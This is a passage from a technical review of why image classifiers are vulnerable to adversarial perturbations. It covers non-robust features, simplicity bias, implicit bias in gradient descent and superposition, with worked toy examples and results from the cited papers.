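Simple models show why a network can learn from perturbations. For a linear classifier with two classes, a perturbation always moves an image along the classifier's weights, forwards for one label and backwards for the other. Multiplying each altered image by its random label and averaging over the whole set cancels out the photographs and leaves the weights. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the training images are at right angles to one another, and finds that even perturbations of a few pixels carry enough information about the classes to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* drops that assumption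 and covers any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough. These proofs suggest that the experiments are weaker evidence about photographs in particular than they seem, since perturbations can pass on what a network has learned from almost any data.

### Why perturbations transfer

If fragile patterns belong to the data, then two networks trained on similar data should both learn them, and a perturbation that reverses them should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using the fixed-rule training set, which they had made with a network design called ResNet-50. They trained five designs on it and recorded how well each did on the true test labels. Separately, they trained the same five designs on ordinary data and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The designs that learned more from ResNet-50's perturbations were also fooled by them more often.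 This relationship held even when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

Five designs are few, and some other property of a design might explain both numbers. Further evidence comes from perturbations that do not transfer. Preetum Nakkiran devised a way to make perturbations that fool one network but not copies of it trained from other starting points. If transfer comes from shared predictive patterns, these perturbations should contain little worth learning. Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, and accuracy after random relabelling fell from 62.0% to 11.3%, barely above chance. After relabelling by the fixed rule, it fell from 33.4% to 7.8%.

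The same experiment shows that some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable. Critics have asked whether the features are real patterns in the data or partly products of the procedure.

These results make two older explanations look less complete. One says that networks overfit, so their decision boundaries tilt arbitrarily and pass close to the data. But perturbations that cross such a boundary would not help another network classify new images. The other, from Goodfellow and colleagues, says that networks behave too much like linear functions. This still explains how small changes add up, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. A third idea, that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning,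 fits their account well, because adversarial training discards some of the information in each image and so should need more images.

### How much ordinary networks depend on these patterns

The relabelling experiments show that a network can classify using fragile patterns alone, but not how much an ordinary network gains from them when it can also use features such as ears and tails. The results in the first table give some idea. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of fragile patterns, lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 95.25% to 90.83%. On the medical images of Mouton and colleagues, the drop was between 2 and 12 percentage points. Evidently, a network could classify most of the pictures it can classify from fragile patterns without using those patterns.

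Fragile patterns that predict well within a dataset can also stop being useful when the images change in ordinary ways. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar defects. The ordinary network for tissue slides fell to 24.9%, while the adversarially trained one scored 45.8%. For retinal scans, the figures were 27.7% and 60.9%. The gap might have been smaller if the ordinary networks had also trained on blurred and noisy images.

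Even within a dataset, fine detail helps with some images and actively misleads on others, according to *Natural Jammers*, a preprint by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. Filtering out fine detail cut the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%. A milder version of the filter raised its accuracy on the second group from 0% to 31.8%.

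That is plausible, and the definition of a useful feature allows for it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. By construction, the first group contains only images that the ordinary network gets right and the second only images that it gets wrong, so almost any disturbance would lower the score on the first group and raise it on the second. Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the second group, but other images replaced them, so the group's size barely changed. Many of these images are probably close to the network's decision boundary.

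### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which non-robust features are easy to see. The data form two clouds, one for each label. The clouds have a Gaussian (bell-curve) shape, with centres at μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how widely the data spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier gives the answer

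sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate in which the classes differ only slightly can still get a large weight if it varies very little within each class.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.2) and let the variances be 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate separates the classes by only a fifth as much as the first, but its standard deviation is a tenth as large, so it classifies 97.7% of points correctly on its own, compared with 84.1% for the first. After the scaling that the definitions require, the first coordinate has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.25, the first coordinate still has a robust usefulness of 0.53, but the second drops to −0.22, because 0.25 is more than the 0.2 between the class centre and the midpoint. The better predictor of the two is therefore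 a useful, non-robust feature.

The best classifier has weights of 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. For points with the label 1, its score averages 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 400 × 0.01) = √5, or about 2.24. It classifies these points correctly when the score is positive, which happens 98.7% of the time. The most damaging shift points in the opposite direction to the weight vector. A shift of length 0.25 in that direction lowers the score by 0.25 × √(1² + 20²), or about 5.01, which cancels the average score and reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance.

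The attacker measures distance in the ordinary way and treats both directions alike. The classifier in effect measures distance relative to the normal spread of the data, so a step of 0.1 in the second coordinate counts as much as a step of 1 in the first. Ilyas and colleagues argue that vulnerability is exactly this mismatch. Their first theorem gives the extra loss that an attack causes when the attacker pays a penalty C for the size of the change:

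extra loss = tr[ ( I + (C·Σ − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions. With C = 200, variances of 1 and 0.01 give an extra loss of about 3.0, while two variances of 0.505, with the same total, give about 0.04. The loss in the theorem measures how well the fitted clouds describe the points, and the attack that raises it most pushes each point further from its own class centre, whichever side it is on. The theorem also does not depend on where the centres are. It therefore supports the claim about misclassification by analogy, and the calculation with the weights is the more direct argument.

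We can reproduce the fixed-rule experiment with the same numbers. If we shift every point by 0.5 towards the opposite class, using the best classifier's weights, and then swap all the labels, a new classifier fitted to this data gives the first coordinate a negative weight because that coordinate is now negatively correlated with the label. It still gives the second coordinate a large positive weight. The new classifier is right about 94% of the time on the original data with the original labels.

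Adversarial training changes what the model learns about the spread of the data. The second theorem says that the learned centres stay the same while the learned covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

λ falls as the attacker's budget grows, so a stronger attacker adds more of the identity matrix and makes the directions look more alike. With 1/λ = 0.25, the learned variances in the example are 1.46 and 0.31, which gives weights of 0.69 and 0.66, compared with 1 and 20 before. Accuracy on unaltered points falls from 98.7% to about 88%, but it is still about 80% under the worst shift of size 0.25.

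A value of 0.25 for 1/λ corresponds to attacks with a typical size of about 0.5, not 0.25. The formula comes from a slightly relaxed problem that fixes only the average attack size. Under the worst shift of size 0.5, the robust classifier classifies about 69% of points correctly, and the ordinary one about 1%.

The direction in which the robust classifier's score rises fastest is also closer to the line joining the two class centres, at 32° from it compared with 76° for the ordinary classifier. According to a third theorem, robust training improves this alignment in the worst case over all possible centres. This result is a simple analogue of the finding that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

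In this example robustness reduces accuracy, but Ilyas and colleagues describe another arrangement of the data in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier, because training uses a predictive feature that it does not need.

A model of two Gaussian clouds can only illustrate what might happen with photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data so that almost all of it is in effect mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10, so the argument has to rest mostly on the experiments with photographs.

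### Faithful explanations and meaningful ones

Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on non-robust features. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network responds to, and meaningful if a person can recognize what it describes. A faithful explanation must include patterns that mean nothing to people, while one limited to recognizable features such as whiskers and ears leaves out part of what produced the answer. Some methods make explanations clearer by building in assumptions about what images should look like, but on this account they hide features that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues propose building human assumptions into the network's training instead. Adversarial training does this by training the network to rely on features that survive changes people consider irrelevant.

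Mouton and colleagues mapped how sensitive a network's output was to each pixel in a CT scan of a kidney. The map for an ordinary network looked almost like noise, and it changed markedly after a small perturbation. The map for a robust network concentrated on the anatomy around the kidney. A doctor would find the second map more reassuring, but it doesn't explain how the first network works.

The formal definitions do not refer to people, so the claim that fragile features are meaningless to people needs a further argument. Presumably it is that people would notice if a feature they could see were reversed, and they do not notice adversarial perturbations. This is a good reason to think that people do not perceive the features when they look at a picture, but a weaker reason to think that they could never understand them. The second coordinate in the Gaussian example is fragile, but its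 role is easy to explain. The classes differ in it only slightly, but it varies so little within each class that the difference is informative. Some non-robust features of photographs might turn out to be similar once someone has isolated and studied them. The conclusion is therefore strongest against explanations that highlight part of an image and depend on a person recognizing it at once. People might still be able to learn unfamiliar patterns from other kinds of explanation, although nobody can say in advance how many such patterns there are or how hard they would be to learn.

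### Alignment with people and complexity

The fixed-rule experiment is good evidence that networks and people can use different features to classify the same photographs. If so, the last step of the hopeful argument fails, at least if understanding a network means recognizing what it responds to.

The experiments provide much less evidence on whether the learned functions are simple, because they measure accuracy on filtered, relabelled and unaltered images, not simplicity in any of its five senses. The definition of a feature provides no evidence of simplicity either, since it admits any function from images to numbers, whatever the length of its description.

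Crawford and colleagues attribute reliance on these features to networks' tendency to learn the simplest features available. The fixed-rule experiment is consistent with that explanation, because the network learned a good deal from the fragile features even though it could have fitted much of its training data using visible ones. But this suggests only that the fragile features are easy for such networks to learn. The visible features may need a longer description, or they may be harder for this kind of network to extract.

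In the Gaussian example, the fragile feature is a single coordinate and the most accurate classifier is linear, so the fragile feature is also simple. The same is true in some artificial datasets that theorists have built by adding to every image a very faint signal that encodes its label. A classifier that uses the signal is perfectly accurate until someone tampers with the signal, and its rule is far shorter than any rule for recognizing a cat. A network strongly biased toward short rules would learn to use the signal rather than the cat's appearance.

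## The case that a preference for simple rules causes the fragility

If fragile features are often simple ones, a learner that prefers simple rules may be fragile because of that preference. An invisible change that flips the network's answer would then be a sign that the network had learned a rule too simple to use most of the evidence in the image, whereas the usual argument treats such a change as evidence that the rule is not simple. Most of the support for this view comes from artificial data, where researchers know in advance which patterns predict the label and how simple each one is.

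### Adding up weak evidence

A very simple rule can be highly accurate and still fail under tiny changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a dataset to demonstrate this. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 coordinates:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} come independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

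Let d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and let p = 0.95 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. Each of the 3,072 weak coordinates has a mean only 0.054 standard deviations from zero, in the direction of the label, so its sign matches the label about 52% of the time. For an example with label 1, however, the sum of the weak coordinates has a mean of 166 and a standard deviation of 55. Because this mean is three standard deviations above zero, the sign of the sum gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

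An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.108, can move every weak coordinate's average from 0.054 to −0.054. No coordinate moves by more than about a ninth of its standard deviation, but the sum now averages three standard deviations below zero, and accuracy drops to 0.13%.

The same attack cannot change the sign of x₁, because it can only reduce a 1 to 0.892. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore scores 95% with or without an attack. Combining x₁ with the sum optimally, using Bayes' rule, raises standard accuracy to about 99.95%, but robust accuracy is still only about 0.6% because the sum usually outweighs x₁.

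Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this trade-off. If a classifier makes errors on a share δ of ordinary examples, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

which is 19δ when p = 0.95. At 99% standard accuracy, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%, and at 96% it can't exceed 76%. We can see where the 19 comes from by comparing two situations. In one, the label is 1, x₁ is correct, and an attacker has reversed the weak coordinates. In the other, the label is −1, nobody has attacked, and x₁ happens to be wrong. The inputs have the same distribution, so the classifier must answer "1" equally often in both. That answer is right under attack and wrong without one. Since x₁ is correct 19 times as often as it is wrong, each unit of ordinary error buys at most 19 units of robust accuracy.

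More data would not help, because the trade-off is a property of the distribution. Attacks also transfer here because every accurate classifier has to use the same weak coordinates, which is the reason Ilyas and colleagues give for transfer. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

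Adding up coordinates is about as simple as a rule can be, and it is fragile, like the classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier. But the rule that uses only x₁ is just as simple, and it is robust. A learner picks the sum because it is more accurate, whether or not the learner favors simple rules. To show that a preference for simplicity causes the fragility, we would need data where networks learn the simple rule even though a more complicated one is at least as accurate and much more robust.

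### Ignoring everything but the simplest pattern

Shah and colleagues built such data. Their motivating example is a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. Colour alone works on nearly every picture except polar bears, and it needs only a simple boundary, meaning, as before, one with few flat pieces. Shape could work on every picture but needs a more complicated boundary.

Shah and colleagues' artificial examples have 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to classify them perfectly. In the linear coordinate, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one cut separates them. In a five-slab coordinate, the classes alternate across five intervals, which takes four cuts, and a seven-slab coordinate takes six. One dataset combines a linear coordinate with 49 five-slab coordinates, and another combines a five-slab coordinate with 49 seven-slab ones.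 They then rotated the data at random so that no pattern lined up with a single input.

They also made an image version by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class have a 0 above a car, and those in the other have a 1 above a truck. The digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles, but GoogLeNet still got 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

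To find out which patterns a trained network used, they ran a randomization test:

1. In every test example, replace the simplest pattern with the same pattern from another example, chosen without regard to its label. Leave everything else alone and measure how well the network still separates the classes.
2. Go back to the original examples, replace all the other patterns in this way, leave the simplest one alone and measure again.

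The measure is the AUC, which is 1 when the network's scores separate the classes perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. Shah and colleagues also looked for universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs, and recorded how much of the ℓ2 budget went to changing the simplest pattern.

| Simplest pattern | Other patterns | AUC, simplest randomized | AUC, others randomized | Share of perturbation on simplest |
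|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate | 49 five-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| Five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 | 99.3% |

The networks used only the simplest pattern. Scrambling all the other patterns barely changed even the networks' numerical scores, so the networks were as confident as before although nearly all the evidence was now random. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several optimizers and activation functions. A network with 2,000 hidden neurons still relied on one linear coordinate when 249 complex ones were also available. The same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy on the complex patterns once the simple coordinate was gone, so those patterns were not too hard to learn.

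Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. In their dataset, the first coordinate equals the label. The second is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for the other. The rest are noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, and its weights on the first coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the second, where d is the number of coordinates. The second coordinate probably gets smaller weights because its positive and negative values cancel out, which leaves it with no linear correlation with the label. Early in training, the gradient does almost nothing to make the network use it, and by the time it could, the first coordinate has already brought the error close to zero.

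A network that relies on one pattern out of many has a smaller margin than it would if it used them all. Suppose an attacker has to move any one coordinate by a distance c before it indicates the wrong class. A network that uses one coordinate fails after a change of length c. A classifier that applies a separate rule to each of 50 coordinates and takes the majority vote fails only after the attacker moves about 25 of them, which takes an ℓ2 change of c × √25, or 5c. With 250 coordinates, it takes about 11c. In general, the margin grows as √d if the classifier uses all d coordinates and stays constant if it uses one. Networks of different designs also learned the same simple pattern, so nearly the same perturbation made all of them misclassify.

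This argument depends on the ℓ2 norm. If the budget is in ℓ∞ along the same coordinates, the attacker can move all of them by c at once, and the majority classifier is no safer than the network that uses one. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, where the budget is in ℓ∞, combining thousands of weak coordinates makes a classifier fragile. Classifiers in the two constructions therefore fail for nearly opposite reasons, and advice to use more of the evidence is sound only if the attack cannot easily reverse that evidence.

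A strong preference for simplicity can reduce standard accuracy too. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could get only 95% right, while the seven-slab coordinates still predicted every label. The networks still used only the linear coordinate. They scored about 94% to 95% on test data but 98% to 99.9% on training data, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a pattern that covered them. Under Mingard and colleagues' explanation of generalization, a simplicity bias should give good results when the true rule is simple. Here, the simplest useful rule was wrong for some examples, and the bias kept the networks from finding a better one.

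Shah and colleagues tried several remedies, including adversarial training and combining independently trained networks, but the networks still did not use the complex patterns. A search over training settings did not help either, though they acknowledge that some variant of ordinary training might.

### Why training passes over robust networks

Other theorists have asked why gradient descent finds fragile networks when robust ones of the same design exist. Their proofs start from what happens when a network has already fitted all its training data and training goes on. With common loss functions, the parameters keep growing, and earlier work established that the proportions among them approach a solution, at least to first order, of this problem:

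minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

N(xᵢ) is the network's output and θ its parameters. Training tends toward the smallest parameters that still give every training example a confident, correct answer. Theorists often cite this tendency, which they call margin maximization, to explain why networks generalize. The margin here is the size of the output relative to the parameters, not the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the two are equivalent, so small parameters also mean robustness.

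*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that this breaks down with just one hidden layer. It gives a small example with d training points in d dimensions. Point j has the value √d in coordinate j and 0 everywhere else. Half the points are labeled 1 and half −1. The two networks below have one neuron per training point. Neuron j outputs wⱼ·x + bⱼ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds the outputs of the neurons for points labeled 1 and subtracts the others.

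- The robust network has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bⱼ = −1.
- The smaller network has wⱼ = xⱼ/d and bⱼ = 0.

We can compare them step by step:

1. On its own training point, a neuron in the robust network computes 2 − 1 = 1, and one in the smaller network computes 1 − 0 = 1. Both networks therefore output exactly 1 or −1, as they should.
2. On any other training point, a neuron in the robust network computes −1, so it outputs 0 and goes on doing so until someone moves the input by at least √d/2. A neuron in the smaller network computes exactly 0, so the slightest push in its direction switches it on.
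3. Now take a positive point and add 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to negative points. This change has a length of 2√2, or about 2.8, however large d is.
4. In the smaller network, each of those d/2 neurons now outputs 4/d. Together they subtract 2, and the network's output goes from 1 to −1.

With d = 3,072, every training point has a length of about 55. The robust network withstands any change shorter than about 28, while a change of length 2.8 makes the network with smaller parameters give the wrong answer. The robust network withstands larger changes because its negative biases keep each neuron off unless the input resembles that neuron's training point. The biases make the parameters larger, because they are nonzero and because the weights have to double to overcome them. Training that favors small parameters therefore tends to produce networks without these biases.

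This pair of networks is an illustration, but the theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers every network with one hidden layer that satisfies the first-order conditions, if the training points are few enough and nearly at right angles to one another. Adding a single perturbation to the examples of one class and subtracting it from those of the other then changes the predicted class of every training example. With m examples, balanced between the classes, the perturbation's length is at most a constant times √(d/m), whereas a robust network exists that withstands changes of order √d. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that training might reach, whatever its width.

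The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, and it covers robustness only on the training examples. In experiments with random points and labels, Vardi and colleagues went well beyond that number of examples, using up to d^1.5 for d input dimensions. At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the minimum confidence, and one small perturbation flipped the classification of all of those. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

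Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by assuming that the data come in k clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. They proved that the same preference for small parameters makes the network both accurate and fragile on new examples. A change of order √(d/k) flips the network's classification of almost any test example, although a network exists that tolerates changes of √d/8. The reason resembles the one in the small example, in that the trained network responds to the directions of all k clusters at once, much like a linear classifier, so an attacker can push along all of them together. Near any given input, a robust network responds only to the direction of that input's cluster.

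They also compared the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores the training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. When the clusters are tight, both classify new examples correctly, but fooling the nearest-neighbour rule takes a change of order √d. On this data, a rule that memorizes every training example is far more robust than the simpler function that training is biased toward.

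These proofs describe where training ends up if it runs forever. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows gradient descent over a finite number of steps on k similar clusters. Starting from small random weights, every neuron that counts toward the positive class ends up pointing at the average of the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. The network then behaves as if it had only two neurons, however many it has. It classifies accurately, but the input changes it tolerates are only about 1/√k as large as those tolerated by a network with a separate neuron for each cluster. The proof assumes that the number of dimensions is at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters, though the same averaging appeared in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

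Training the network to predict which cluster each example belongs to fixes the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues proved that each neuron then learns one cluster, and that adding up the cluster probabilities for each class gives a classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. A fragile network can also fit the cluster labels, but gradient descent does not end up there, even though it does produce a fragile network when trained on the coarser class labels.

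They tested this on real images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks that learned all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-group task better than networks that learned only the two groups. However, in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ten-class network had 0.0% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Averaging across classes can't fully explain this unless networks also average over finer categories within each class, such as different kinds of dog.

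### Changing what the network prefers

If a preference for averages causes the fragility, then changing the preference should change the robustness. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) tried this on clustered data by raising each neuron's output to a power p and dividing it by ‖w‖^(p−1), where w is the neuron's weight vector. For inputs of length 1, this is the same as multiplying the ordinary output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and w. When p = 1, the neuron is ordinary. With a larger p, it responds much more weakly to inputs at a wide angle to w.

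This changes which way neurons turn early in training. Suppose a neuron for the positive class points 30° from one positive cluster centre and 60° from another, with the two centres at right angles. When p = 1, both clusters pull on it equally, so it turns toward their average, at 45° from each. When p = 3, the pulls are proportional to cos² 30° and cos² 60°, or 0.75 and 0.25, so the combined pull points about 18° from the nearer centre and the neuron turns toward that centre. When p = 2, the combined pull points in the neuron's current direction, so the neuron doesn't turn.

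Min and Vidal then compared the two kinds of classifier, with cluster centres of length 1. The classifier that uses the two class averages fails at changes of about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, which is 0.32 for ten clusters. The classifier with a neuron for each cluster and p of at least 2 tolerates changes of up to about 0.71, regardless of K. They proved this for classifiers constructed by hand, and only conjectured that training would find them. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary neurons in a slightly different setting. For p = 3, the evidence is a partial analysis of early training and a simulation with ten clusters, in which neurons learned the individual centres.

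Networks with larger p were also more robust when sorting MNIST digits into odd and even, and slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. But their neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that these networks kept more distinct patterns within each class, since the networks' internal responses to the training images varied along more directions.

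These results count against the idea that gradient descent inevitably produces fragile networks. They fit well with the idea that the fragility comes from one kind of simplicity, dependence on very few directions, because the altered networks depend on more directions and tolerate larger changes to their inputs. Whether the altered networks are less simple overall depends on the measure. "Match the input to the nearest of ten centres" takes only slightly longer to describe than "compare two averages".

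### From artificial data to photographs

The obvious objection is that researchers designed these datasets to have a simple pattern that leads to a small margin. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Explaining ordinary adversarial examples this way would require showing that the fragile patterns in photographs are the simplest useful ones, which nobody has done. Counting the pieces of a boundary requires knowing which patterns the data contain, and no one has such a list for photographs. Crawford and colleagues interpret their results as suggesting that non-robust features are the simplest ones available, but they did not measure this.

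Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias without requiring a list of patterns. A network has this kind of bias if a small set of directions in the input space meets two conditions. First, when the part of one input that lies along those directions is combined with the remaining part of another input, the network's output is about the same as for the first input. Second, a new network trained only on the remaining parts still reaches high accuracy, which shows that they contain useful information the original network did not use.

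They proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer behave this way on a class of artificial data much more general than the dataset in Shah and colleagues' proof. The coordinates must be independent of one another once the label is known, and exactly one must separate the classes with a single cut and a large enough gap. Under some further technical conditions, if training converges, the network depends on that coordinate alone, no matter how many others could separate the classes with more cuts.

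Morwani and colleagues also report the bias on real photographs from Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet) and from a dataset of land birds and water birds. When they trained further networks on information the earlier ones had not used and combined them all, the combination was considerably more robust to random noise. This answers part of the objection, since it shows that the networks left useful information in the photographs unused. But resistance to random noise is a much weaker property than resistance to an attack. A network that depends on a few directions may also be robust if the classes lie far apart along them, so the finding does not show that the directions the networks use are the fragile ones.

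The bias also appears to be less extreme in networks trained on photographs. In the artificial data, one simple pattern is enough to classify everything or nearly everything, so a network gains little by learning more. Photographs probably contain no such pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks learn a nearly linear rule first and then add more complicated distinctions to it. In the fixed-rule experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the network's answers reflected both the visible and the invisible evidence, whereas a network as strongly biased as those trained on slabs would have used only one. A milder version of the view could still be true, in which networks give simple patterns too much weight and so have smaller margins than they could.

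The simplest pattern in the stacked pictures was the digit, which anyone can see. The network was fragile, but a person can accurately say that it uses the digit and ignores the vehicle. A preference for simple rules can therefore make a network fragile without making it hard to understand. The hopeful argument about understanding is less certain for ordinary photographs, where the simplest useful patterns might be recognizable, like a white background, or might be faint regularities in the pixels that no one would think to look for.

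## The case that fragility comes from many features sharing few neurons

The explanations so far attribute fragility to the patterns a network learns, but it may instead come from how the network stores them. If a network packs many features into few neurons, an attacker can activate one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones. The attack would look like noise even if a person could recognize every one of those features.

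### Storing more features than dimensions

Each neuron in a layer outputs a number, called its activation. In this line of work, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If a network has a feature for whiskers, a picture with whiskers moves the activations along that direction. The activations h are then a sum over all the features present:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k + b

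Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant.

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition means using this extra room to represent more features than there are neurons. It works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because then few overlapping features are present at once.

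Features that share neurons interfere with each other. Later layers read feature j by taking the dot product of h with fⱼ, so every other feature i that is present adds aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) to the reading. A network can remove small false readings by subtracting a fixed amount from each reading and replacing negative results with zero. This works on ordinary inputs, where the false contributions are few and partly cancel, but an attacker can choose an input whose false contributions all have the same sign.

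### How small activations add up

Suppose a layer of 100 neurons stores 100 features, one per neuron. We add a feature for whiskers whose direction has a component of 0.1 on every neuron. This direction has length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and it overlaps with each of the other features by 0.1. The network subtracts 0.3 from every reading and sets negative results to zero.

1. An ordinary picture contains grass and brick, each at strength 1. The false reading for whiskers is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which the subtraction removes.
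2. A picture contains whiskers at strength 1 and nothing else. Every neuron has an activation of 0.1. The reading for whiskers is 1, or 0.7 after the subtraction, and the readings for all the other features drop to zero.
3. An attacker takes an empty picture and adds each of the 100 other features at strength 0.1. Every neuron again has an activation of 0.1, so the reading for whiskers is again 0.7.

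The layer is in the same state in the second and third cases, so the rest of the network responds identically to both. The attacker has added traces of grass, brick and 98 other things, all unrelated to whiskers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in the workshop paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give this as the reason adversarial perturbations look like noise. If they are right, a perturbation's strange appearance is only weak evidence that the network has learned strange features. They add that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where an attacker can exploit the overlaps again.

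As in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, many small changes add up, but here they are changes to features inside the network rather than to pixels. The attacker's gain again depends on the norm. If the budget limits the change to each feature, changing all 101 features moves the reading for whiskers 11 times as far as changing the whiskers feature alone. If it limits the straight-line length of the whole change, the reading moves only √2 times as far. More generally, when M features are spread evenly over n dimensions, the gain under this second limit is √(M/n). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that is about 2.2, or a factor of 5 in squared error.

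### Toy networks with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of x is one feature, and the matching column of W is its direction, so Elhage and colleagues could measure every overlap between directions exactly. They could also control superposition indirectly through sparsity, because these networks store more features when the features are sparser. For each feature, they worked out the ℓ2 attack that would change it most, then used whichever attack did the most damage. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also acknowledged compelling theories of adversarial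 examples that do not involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the experiment to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a feature was present from 100% down to 10%. Their main attack adds a little noise to the input and then takes one gradient step, producing a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a clear dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

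They leave the dip unexplained, but the geometry suggests a reason. Two features that point in opposite directions have an overlap of −1, so raising one lowers the reading of the other. If the other feature is absent, its reading falls below zero and the ReLU sets it to zero. An attacker can therefore use one feature in such a pair to hide the other, but not to make it seem present.

Gorton and Lewis next trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks that they mapped in detail, mean interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. So in these toy networks, changing superposition changes robustness, and adversarial training reduces superposition. However, the robust networks often resisted attacks better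 than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others at the same total amount of superposition.

These networks only copy their inputs, so "vulnerable" means that an attack increases the copying error. The experiment doesn't include classification errors, such as labeling a dog as a ship.

### Indirect evidence from an image classifier

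The true features of a real image classifier are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four stages of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using versions trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since activations are harder to rebuild when there are more features and they overlap more.

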